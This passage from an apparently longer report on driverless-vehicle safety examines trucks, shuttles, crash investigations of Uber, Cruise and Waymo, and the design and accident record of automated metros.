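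Drivers' and safety groups had opposed it. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the Truck Safety Coalition called the idea "regulatory malpractice" and complained that the industry had provided so little information. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), accused driverless-vehicle companies of fighting "even minimal transparency". Aurora replied that it had shown that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles.

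Aurora's position is plausible on a straight road at night, where a flashing light should be visible from much further away than a reflector on the ground, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to place it. Triangles work better near a bend or the crest of a hill, where one placed well behind the truck can warn drivers before the truck comes into view. A triangle 200 feet back gives a driver travelling at 67 mph about two seconds of extra warning. Driverless trucks have not yet stopped on shoulders often enough for crash data to show which warning works better.

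A year earlier, OOIDA had complained more broadly that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting left truckers uninformed, in a letter quoted in Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). This is partly right, because companies must report serious crashes but not mileage. OOIDA has a motive to object, since driverless trucks may replace the jobs of the people it represents, but that does not weaken this point.

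### Buses, shuttles and passengers on their feet

Driverless buses have mostly been small, slow shuttles with an attendant on board. One of the first in the United States began carrying the public in Las Vegas in November 2017 and was hit the same day by a delivery truck reversing slowly. The shuttle had stopped, as designed, but did not back away. Federal investigators blamed the truck driver and also noted that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controls.

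In August 2021, a Toyota shuttle with staff aboard hit a visually impaired athlete at a crossing in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. Japan's first Level 4 service, which runs small carts along a former railway line in the town of Eiheiji, opened in May 2023, and one of the carts bumped into a bicycle that autumn. In Scotland, a trial from 2023 to 2025 ran full-size buses with safety drivers at up to 50 mph on a 14-mile route across the Forth Road Bridge. It ended because too few people used it. None of these services published enough mileage data to calculate a useful crash rate.

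A bus has a problem that a robotaxi avoids by giving everyone a seat and a belt. Standing passengers who are holding a rail can usually cope with a deceleration of 1 or 2 metres per second squared, but an emergency stop at 7 will throw many of them over. Gentle braking takes far more road:

| Speed | Stop at 1 m/s² | Stop at 2 m/s² | Stop at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 15 m | 8 m | 2 m |
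| 40 km/h | 62 m | 31 m | 9 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a bus travelling at 40 km/h, the software must either brake hard enough to hurt the passengers or hit the pedestrian. Human bus drivers face the same choice, but they can often avoid it by noticing a distracted pedestrian early and slowing down. Low speed helps, which is one reason most shuttles are driven slowly. Longer-range sensors and better prediction would also help by allowing gentler braking.

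Needless braking is also more serious on a bus. In February 2020, a shuttle from the French company EasyMile braked abruptly from about 7 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger slid from a seat to the floor. NHTSA suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles across the country until the company made changes, including adding seat belts. The shuttle had not hit anything, so a safety record based only on collisions would not include the injury.

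## Investigations of crashes and rule violations on the road

Crash rates don't show why crashes happen, so investigators reconstruct individual incidents from vehicle logs, camera recordings and interviews. Two federal agencies do most of this work in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't enforce them. NHTSA looks for defects and can press a company into a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software change.

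### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one employee in the driver's seat. The car's own data, which the investigators set out in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), show what the software made of her:

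| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
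| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, about 350 feet away. But the software used an object's past positions to predict its path, and it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to watch for them.

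The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a sudden increase in braking, the software paused so that it could check the hazard or the employee could take over. It did not alert the employee during the pause. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Instead, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, in this case 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

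Braking could have softened the impact considerably. The car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Uber later raised that limit fourfold. Under the new limit, a car that began braking at once would have slowed to about 24 mph after 22 metres.

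The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, a simple form of runtime checker, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The radars of the two systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

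That left the employee to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on a phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which mattered more because it had already removed the other safeguards. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

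Uber's crash record had given little warning. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. The test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake without the pause. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

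### The Cruise car in San Francisco

Uber gave investigators comprehensive data, but Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its licence for failing to disclose information to them.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition after a sideswipe, but not with a person under the car. According to NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that the same thing could happen after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 affected vehicles.

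By the morning after the crash, before the company briefed officials, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed those briefings in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The report found that Cruise meant to play a full video and let it "speak for itself", mentioning the dragging only if someone asked.

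| Audience | What Cruise showed or said at first |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video over a poor connection, then a full copy within hours; no spoken mention of the dragging |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video over a poor connection; no spoken mention of the dragging |
| California's utilities regulator | Offered the video, which Cruise staff say the regulator declined |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video, with a full discussion of the dragging |
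| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian |

The DMV said that the video it saw stopped before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but could not establish from the computer records which version the DMV saw. Its review is limited because Cruise and General Motors commissioned it and the lawyers did not interview any regulators. The firm still criticized Cruise harshly, finding that managers had been "fixated" on correcting reports that their car had caused the crash. Fortune (2024) quotes it as calling Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent".

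The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's first written report to NHTSA had also left out that the car dragged the pedestrian. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

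When a driverless car crashes, there is no driver to question, so the operator's recordings may be the only complete account. Investigators of any driverless fleet depend on getting these recordings quickly and in full.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's most revealing cases of 2025 and 2026 are mostly ones in which nobody was hurt. It recalled its software three times between December 2025 and July 2026, and none of the three recall reports lists an injury:

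| Fault | Cars | Remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 | More violations; NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 |
| Slowing but not stopping for flood water | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, April 2026 | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Driving into freeway work zones | 3,871 | New software, June 2026 | More incursions; California freeway ban in November |

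American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

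The fault affected Waymo's whole fleet. Waymo explained the cause in the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The feature had not caused this problem before, so the update to one part of the software had created a danger in another.

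Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November. By then the company knew of 12 police citations but no collisions connected with the fault. On 2 December it decided to issue a recall. In *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Shepardson (2025) quotes the company as saying that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

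Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had meanwhile counted 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district quoted by Government Technology. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and was still making the same request.

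At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. The November software fix could not have prevented a person's wrong answer. Employing only US-based agents, as some critics of remote assistance want, would not have prevented it either, because this agent was in Michigan.

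In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and the agency noted most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The timing alone doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period since then includes about nine months of school. If the fix had cut the rate of violations by three quarters, more than half would still have come after it. But Waymo had meant to remove the fault, and even a much lower rate would mean that some cause remained. Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging, although a car gets a citation only if a camera or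 a police officer catches it.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had got out of a car in the drop-off queue and run across the road from between two waiting vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services.

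Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked to less than 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That comparison is plausible. If the software and the human driver both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the software would have needed to start only about 0.3 seconds earlier to produce the difference between 6 and 14 mph, which is well within a computer's ability.

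But the model driver starts at the software's speed, so the comparison doesn't test whether 17 mph was too fast. Braking distance is proportional to the change in the square of speed, which is $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$ for slowing from 17 mph to 6 and $15^2 = 225$ for stopping from 15 mph. A car going 15 mph, which was the speed limit 40 feet earlier, would therefore have stopped before the point of impact. A careful person who saw children leaving a line of cars might well have slowed to 15 mph or less.

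NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account describes a queue of parents' cars for the school. The difference matters because a child is easier to anticipate beside such a queue than behind a single parked vehicle.

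### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove into it, according to Waymo's filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software therefore made the wrong decision about a hazard it had detected, unlike the software in the Tempe crash, which never recognised what was in front of it. Waymo had already considered this kind of hazard, since it had published a simulation of a flooded street in February.

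Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such restrictions depend on forecasting where water will collect, so the cars still need to respond safely when the forecast is wrong.

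### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. Baron reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and that one of its engineering directors said construction and police activity could be different on freeways. Construction and police activity both soon caused problems for Waymo there.

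In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo told NHTSA that the software may have either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that entered a work zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up as police lights came into view.

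Waymo stopped driving on freeways the next day. In June it installed software meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one by mistake. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before it finished updating the fleet.

The problem came back within five months. On 5 November three cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, according to Potter, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The June update had improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone, which may be why it did not help on Interstate 280.

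On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from testing its driverless cars or carrying passengers in them on any freeway in California, because the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents", but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It has continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

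Calling the incidents "isolated" is hard to defend. By Waymo's account, 13 cars had entered work zones on three days in April and May, and cars did so again after both the April restrictions and the June software. The DMV had a strong case for requiring evidence before the cars return, because those two corrections had not been enough.

### When a whole fleet fails together

A fault shared by every car in a fleet may cause no trouble for months, until a bus, a road closure or a power cut exposes it in many cars at once.

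On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask Waymo's remote staff to confirm that they should proceed, and so many asked at once that the staff fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

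A rough calculation shows how quickly such a system can seize up. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, about the number Waymo reported in February 2026, and each answer takes 20 seconds. Together they can handle 210 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars that each ask for help every half-hour would send 100 requests a minute, and hardly any would have to wait. Now suppose that 800 cars in one city reach a dark signal after every minute of driving and ask about each one. The agents can then answer each car only once every

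$$\frac{800}{210} \approx 3.8 \text{ minutes}$$

Each car would drive for one minute and stand still for nearly three. At any moment, almost 600 of the 800 cars would be blocking a junction or lane, even though every car was working as designed and every agent answering promptly.

Averages hide this kind of failure. A fleet with ten cars stuck every day has the same monthly total as one with 300 stuck on a single day and none on other days. Ten stranded cars spread over a city are a nuisance, but 300 could hold up fire engines and ambulances during a power cut, when people may need them. Remote assistance cannot be the main safeguard against such an event unless the company employs enough people for the worst day or designs the cars to manage without them.

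The work-zone cases fit the same pattern. Five of Waymo's cars made the same kind of error on one day in April, and seven did on one day in May. Waymo's simulations can miss this kind of fault, and when they do, each car the company adds to the road has the fault too.

Shared software also lets a company respond to a failure quickly across its fleet. Waymo applied flood restrictions to all its cars within a day and installed new freeway software on them within two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain several thousand human drivers. But a bad fix would also reach every car.

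### What injury statistics leave out

Waymo usually responds to violations by citing its injury record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it pointed to its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The record is real, but it excludes violations that hurt nobody, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report them. Outsiders learned of these events from school cameras, news reports, a social media clip and Waymo's own filings.

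The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the violations posed little danger. By the end of January 2026, Austin and Atlanta had recorded 32 violations, none of which led to a collision. Under the zero-failure rule, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a collision per violation was below about 9 per cent. Waymo can reasonably argue that the true figure is far lower, because its cars could still detect and brake for a child while passing the bus. But stopping for the bus is meant to protect children when detection or braking comes too late.

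Case reports describe a failure in detail but not how often it happens. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to work out a rate of violations. Publicly, Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the 12 citations in the seven weeks before the fix amount to one for every 1,750 encounters. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because many would not have led to a citation and some of the encounters may have been with buses that had not stopped.

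They also cannot show whether human drivers illegally pass school buses less often than Waymo's cars do. Waymo's safety board considered the human rate before deciding on the recall, but the company's filing gave no figures. In the Austin case of 12 January, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus while its stop arms were out. The cameras on the bus recorded all six. If a school district also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same bus stops.

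## Driverless metros: design, record and accidents

Metros were easier to automate than cars because their builders control what gets onto the track. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people and vehicles out, and many driverless lines also have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. The remaining obstacles are mostly other trains, which a railway can locate without image recognition. Trains on London's Victoria line ran automatically between stations in 1968, with an operator in the cab to work the doors. Driverless lines followed in the 1980s, long before neural networks could reliably detect pedestrians.

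Most automated metros divide the work among three systems. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how they work in Washington. Automatic train operation starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. Automatic train supervision handles routes and timetables. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and limits their speed, and it can override the other two systems, like the runtime checkers in some driverless cars. In Washington, even the control centre cannot change the speed limits that the protection system sends to a train.

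The protection system treats the track ahead as unsafe until it receives evidence that the track is clear. A train may move only while it has permission, so a dead radio or a lost message should bring it to a stop. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It suits a railway because the same system also controls the trains following a stopped one, so a stopped train is usually safe from being hit from behind, unlike a car stopped on a freeway.

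### From position report to emergency brake

The modern form of train protection is communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains and trackside equipment exchange data continuously by radio. According to the US federal transit agency (FTA, 2022), the system compares each train's speed and position with the state of the track to create a moving safe zone around it.

The train first measures its position, typically by counting wheel turns and correcting the count when it passes markers fixed to the track. It then radios its position and speed to a zone controller, a computer in charge of one stretch of line.

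The zone controller sends back a movement authority, the point up to which the train may travel. That point might be just short of the train ahead or of a junction that another train is using. Rail Engineer's *Demystifying the safe braking model* explains that the controller keeps recalculating this point as the train in front moves.

The computer on board then works out a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train could still stop in time. It has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a train is travelling at speed $v$ and accelerates at $a$ for a time $t$ before the brakes take hold, then slows at a guaranteed rate $b$. It needs a distance of

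$$s = vt + \frac{at^2}{2} + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}$$

At 22 metres per second (50 mph), with illustrative values of 1.5 seconds for $t$, 1 metre per second squared for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$, the train needs about 380 metres to stop, compared with 242 metres for an ordinary stop at 1 metre per second squared. If the train's speed exceeds the limit, the protection system applies the emergency brake, whatever the driver or the automatic driving system is doing.

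The formula is the RSS following distance without the allowance for the front car's braking. Metro designers normally assume that the train ahead could stop dead. That assumption would make motorway traffic unworkable, but it is practical on a metro because a train covers 380 metres in 17 seconds and even busy lines rarely run trains less than 90 seconds apart.

Older systems divide the track into fixed blocks and keep a following train out of any occupied block. Washington's blocks were between 39 and 1,565 feet (12 and 477 metres) long, so a train with only its last wheels in the longest block still closed all of it. Communications-based train control (CBTC) lets trains run closer together, but it depends on more software.

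### Integrity level 4 and the software of Paris line 14

European rail standards grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. At the highest grade, safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), each function may fail dangerously between once in 100 million hours and once in a billion hours. A network of 100 trains, each running 20 hours a day, accumulates 730,000 train-hours a year. If each train had one such function, failing at the highest rate allowed, the network would have a dangerous failure about once in 137 years.

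Nobody can establish that by running trains, because under the zero-failure rule it would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 410 years for the same network. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and usually have two or more computers check each other. Software does not wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in writing it. The standards therefore specify how developers must write, check and document it. A SIL 4 label on software shows that its developers followed a demanding process, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate.

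Paris line 14 opened in 1998 without drivers. Its supplier, Matra, wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers begin with a short mathematical description of what must always be true, for example that two trains never have authority over the same piece of track. They add detail in stages until the description is close to a program, and at each stage they must prove that the new version still satisfies the previous one. Software then translates the last version into code.

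The project produced about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. A computer proved more than 90 per cent of the roughly 27,800 statements that needed proof by itself, and people guided it through the rest. Matra's engineers reported in 1999 that later testing had found no bugs in the proved code. The metro's computers also attached a check code to each number they processed, so that a hardware error would produce an invalid code and stop the train.

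The proof shows that the program meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification covers every hazard or that the trackside equipment reports accurate information. Both kinds of failure have since caused collisions on other railways whose software had no such proof.

### How safe the unattended lines have been

Driverless metros have a good reputation for safety, but there is little public evidence for comparing them precisely with driven ones. The public transport association UITP counts lines and kilometres. Many large metros share performance data confidentially through a benchmarking group at Imperial College London. Waymo publishes tables of injuries and distance travelled alongside a human benchmark, but metros have no public equivalent.

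Serious metro collisions are rare even with drivers, so a few years without one is weak evidence that automation makes a line safer. According to KSL, Vance Tsuda, the project director of Honolulu's driverless line, said there had been no crashes or injuries associated with automation in its three years. Washington's Metro has had one collision that killed passengers in 50 years. At that rate, a network of the same size would have a 94 per cent chance of going three years without one, and Honolulu's line is far shorter.

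Driverless lines elsewhere have had serious accidents. In 1993, a driverless train in Osaka ran past its stopping point at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2022, a passenger in Shanghai died after being trapped between a train and the platform doors on an unattended line. Platform doors prevent falls, which cause far more deaths on most metros than collisions do, but they create a gap where someone can be caught.

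A simple comparison of injury rates would favour driverless lines for reasons unrelated to drivers. Driverless lines are newer on average, have newer signalling and more often have platform doors. Comparing one line before and after conversion would remove some of these differences, but Paris added platform doors when it automated line 1, so the effect of removing drivers is hard to isolate even there. The evidence indicates that well-protected driverless lines are very safe, but not how much of that safety comes from automation.

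### Four accidents and what failed

Official investigations reveal more about the weak points than these statistics do. Two of the four accidents below happened on driverless lines in passenger service, and the other two involved automatic train control with drivers on board.

| Accident | Who was in charge of the trains | What failed | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, June 2009 | Operators; the rear train was in automatic mode | Sensing | 9 dead, 52 taken to hospital |
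| Hong Kong, March 2019 | Drivers, during a night test without passengers | Software | 2 drivers taken to hospital |
| Yokohama, June 2019 | Nobody on board | Wiring, then the design of the controls | 17 injured, 12 of them seriously |
| Kuala Lumpur, May 2021 | A driver on one train and nobody driving the other | Two onboard computers, then people | 47 seriously injured |

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The metro detected trains with track circuits, in which a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of a block of track. A train's wheels divert the signal, and if the receiver gets none, the system treats the block as occupied. A broken wire therefore normally makes the block show as occupied, which is safe. At Fort Totten, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter leaked through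 the equipment rack to the receiver and resembled the real signal, so the system reported the block as empty while a train was in it.

The fault had gone on for five days. Technicians had replaced a part and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, which also strengthened the false signal. After that, the system failed to detect almost every train as it crossed the block. An undetected train received no speed command, which under the fail-safe design meant it had to stop, but most trains had enough momentum to roll into the next block, where the system detected them again. The train that was hit had entered at only about 25 mph because of congestion, and it stopped with its whole length inside the faulty block. The train behind it received a command to go at 55 mph.

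That train's operator pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late. The control centre had little chance of noticing the fault, because its computers generated about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week and many cleared themselves. The protection system also did not keep track of where trains had been, so it did not treat it as a fault when a train disappeared from detection between two stations.

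After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro had developed a better test for track circuits that would have revealed this fault. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test.

After the crash, Metro made its operators drive by hand. In an Associated Press interview carried by KSL, Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, said the fault had nothing to do with the automatic driving system, which Metro has since restored. Clarke is right about the cause, because the same protection system governs trains in manual mode, and an operator driving by hand would also have received the 55 mph command. But automation may have affected how the operator responded. The NTSB noted that people tend to miss the failures of a system that has always worked.

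At 2:44 am on 18 March 2019, two trains collided on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line while the operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new CBTC system. One train, travelling at 19 km/h, hit another that was crossing between tracks at 31 km/h. *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that regulates rail safety in Hong Kong, traced the cause to a programming error made in July 2017.

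The system had three zone controllers. The second kept an exact copy of the first's data and could take over immediately. MTR had wanted a third in case both failed. The designers deliberately did not copy everything to it, because bad data could then have disabled all three. When the third controller took over, it was supposed to rebuild the missing data, including the rule that only one train at a time could use the crossover. Because of the programming error, it never ran the routine that rebuilt the data, so it had no data on the crossover and let both trains in.

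This was a reasonable defence against shared failures, but it put the railway under the control of software that its developers had barely tested. The design documents did not mention that the crossover data would have to be rebuilt, so nobody wrote a test for it. The contractor also had not fully simulated conflicting routes with the first two controllers out of action. Investigators ran that case in a simulator after the crash, and the simulated trains also collided.

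An independent safety assessor had warned MTR in October 2018 about weaknesses in the software's development. In February and March 2019 it called the likelihood of an unsafe incident unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening to passengers but continued the rehearsals, which were outside the assessor's remit. Consultants to the investigation also found that people had misread a slide presentation as permission to go ahead. Tsang reports in *MTR Corp blames French contractor Thales* that MTR held the contractor responsible. EMSD agreed about the programming error but said that MTR should have relied less on the contractor.

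On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, a light metro on rubber tyres, left its terminus in the wrong direction. It reached 25 km/h and hit a buffer built to absorb an impact at 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) found that a cable had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke. The train used one wire to set its motors to outbound and another to set them to inbound. If neither wire carried current, the motors kept their existing setting. The outbound wire broke during the previous outbound trip, less than an hour before the accident, and nobody noticed because the train was already going the right way. The train then returned to the terminus normally, using the inbound wire. When the control system ordered it outbound again, neither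 wire carried current, so the motors stayed set to inbound.

Two checks should have caught this. The station's computer confirmed the train's direction, but it used a separate wire, which selected the leading cab and was working. The train also had a detector for running backwards, intended for trains rolling back on a hill, but it needed a signal from one of the two dead wires.

A broken wire started the accident, but the train's design made the break dangerous. On an ordinary train, losing the direction signal would also have cut power to the motors. The line's older trains did not store the direction of travel, so they would not have moved either. The new trains combined a circuit based on the older ones with a motor controller from ordinary railways, and each had worked well in its original setting. The operator, the train builder and the equipment makers held more than 60 design meetings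 without settling who was responsible for overall safety. Six other Japanese operators of driverless lines used systems that compared several direction signals and kept the train still if the signals differed.

**Kuala Lumpur.** The collision on 24 May 2021 began with a breakdown that the automatic system handled safely. Selangor Journal reports the transport minister's account of the investigation. One of a train's two onboard control computers failed at 6:26 pm, and staff took the train out of service. The second failed at 8:13 pm on the way to the depot, leaving the empty train stranded between two stations. The control centre sent a driver to drive it manually to the next station, but the driver set off in the opposite direction. Controllers had been holding a train with 213 passengers at a station to protect the stranded train. They released the passenger train without confirming that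 the empty one was back under automatic control, and the two collided.

The Vibes' *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (2021) reports that investigators found the trains were well maintained but procedures were poorly followed, and that they made 23 recommendations. Free Malaysia Today's *Probe on train collision completed, AGC to decide next step, says Wee* (2022) reports that 47 passengers were seriously injured.

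A National Academies Press guide to CBTC systems describes a mode in which a person drives while the system still enforces speed limits. That mode requires a working computer on the train, and this train had lost both of its computers. The safety of two trains then depended on people carrying out a procedure they seldom used. The official who led the inquiry said that such failures were rare. Bainbridge had given that rarity as the reason operators would be out of practice when they had to take over.

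### What machine learning adds

Conventional train protection accounts for other trains, junctions and speed limits, but it does not detect a fallen tree, a car on a level crossing or a person on the track. This matters little on a sealed metro. On an open railway, a driver watches for these hazards, so a driverless train would need cameras, lidar or radar, and software to interpret their data.

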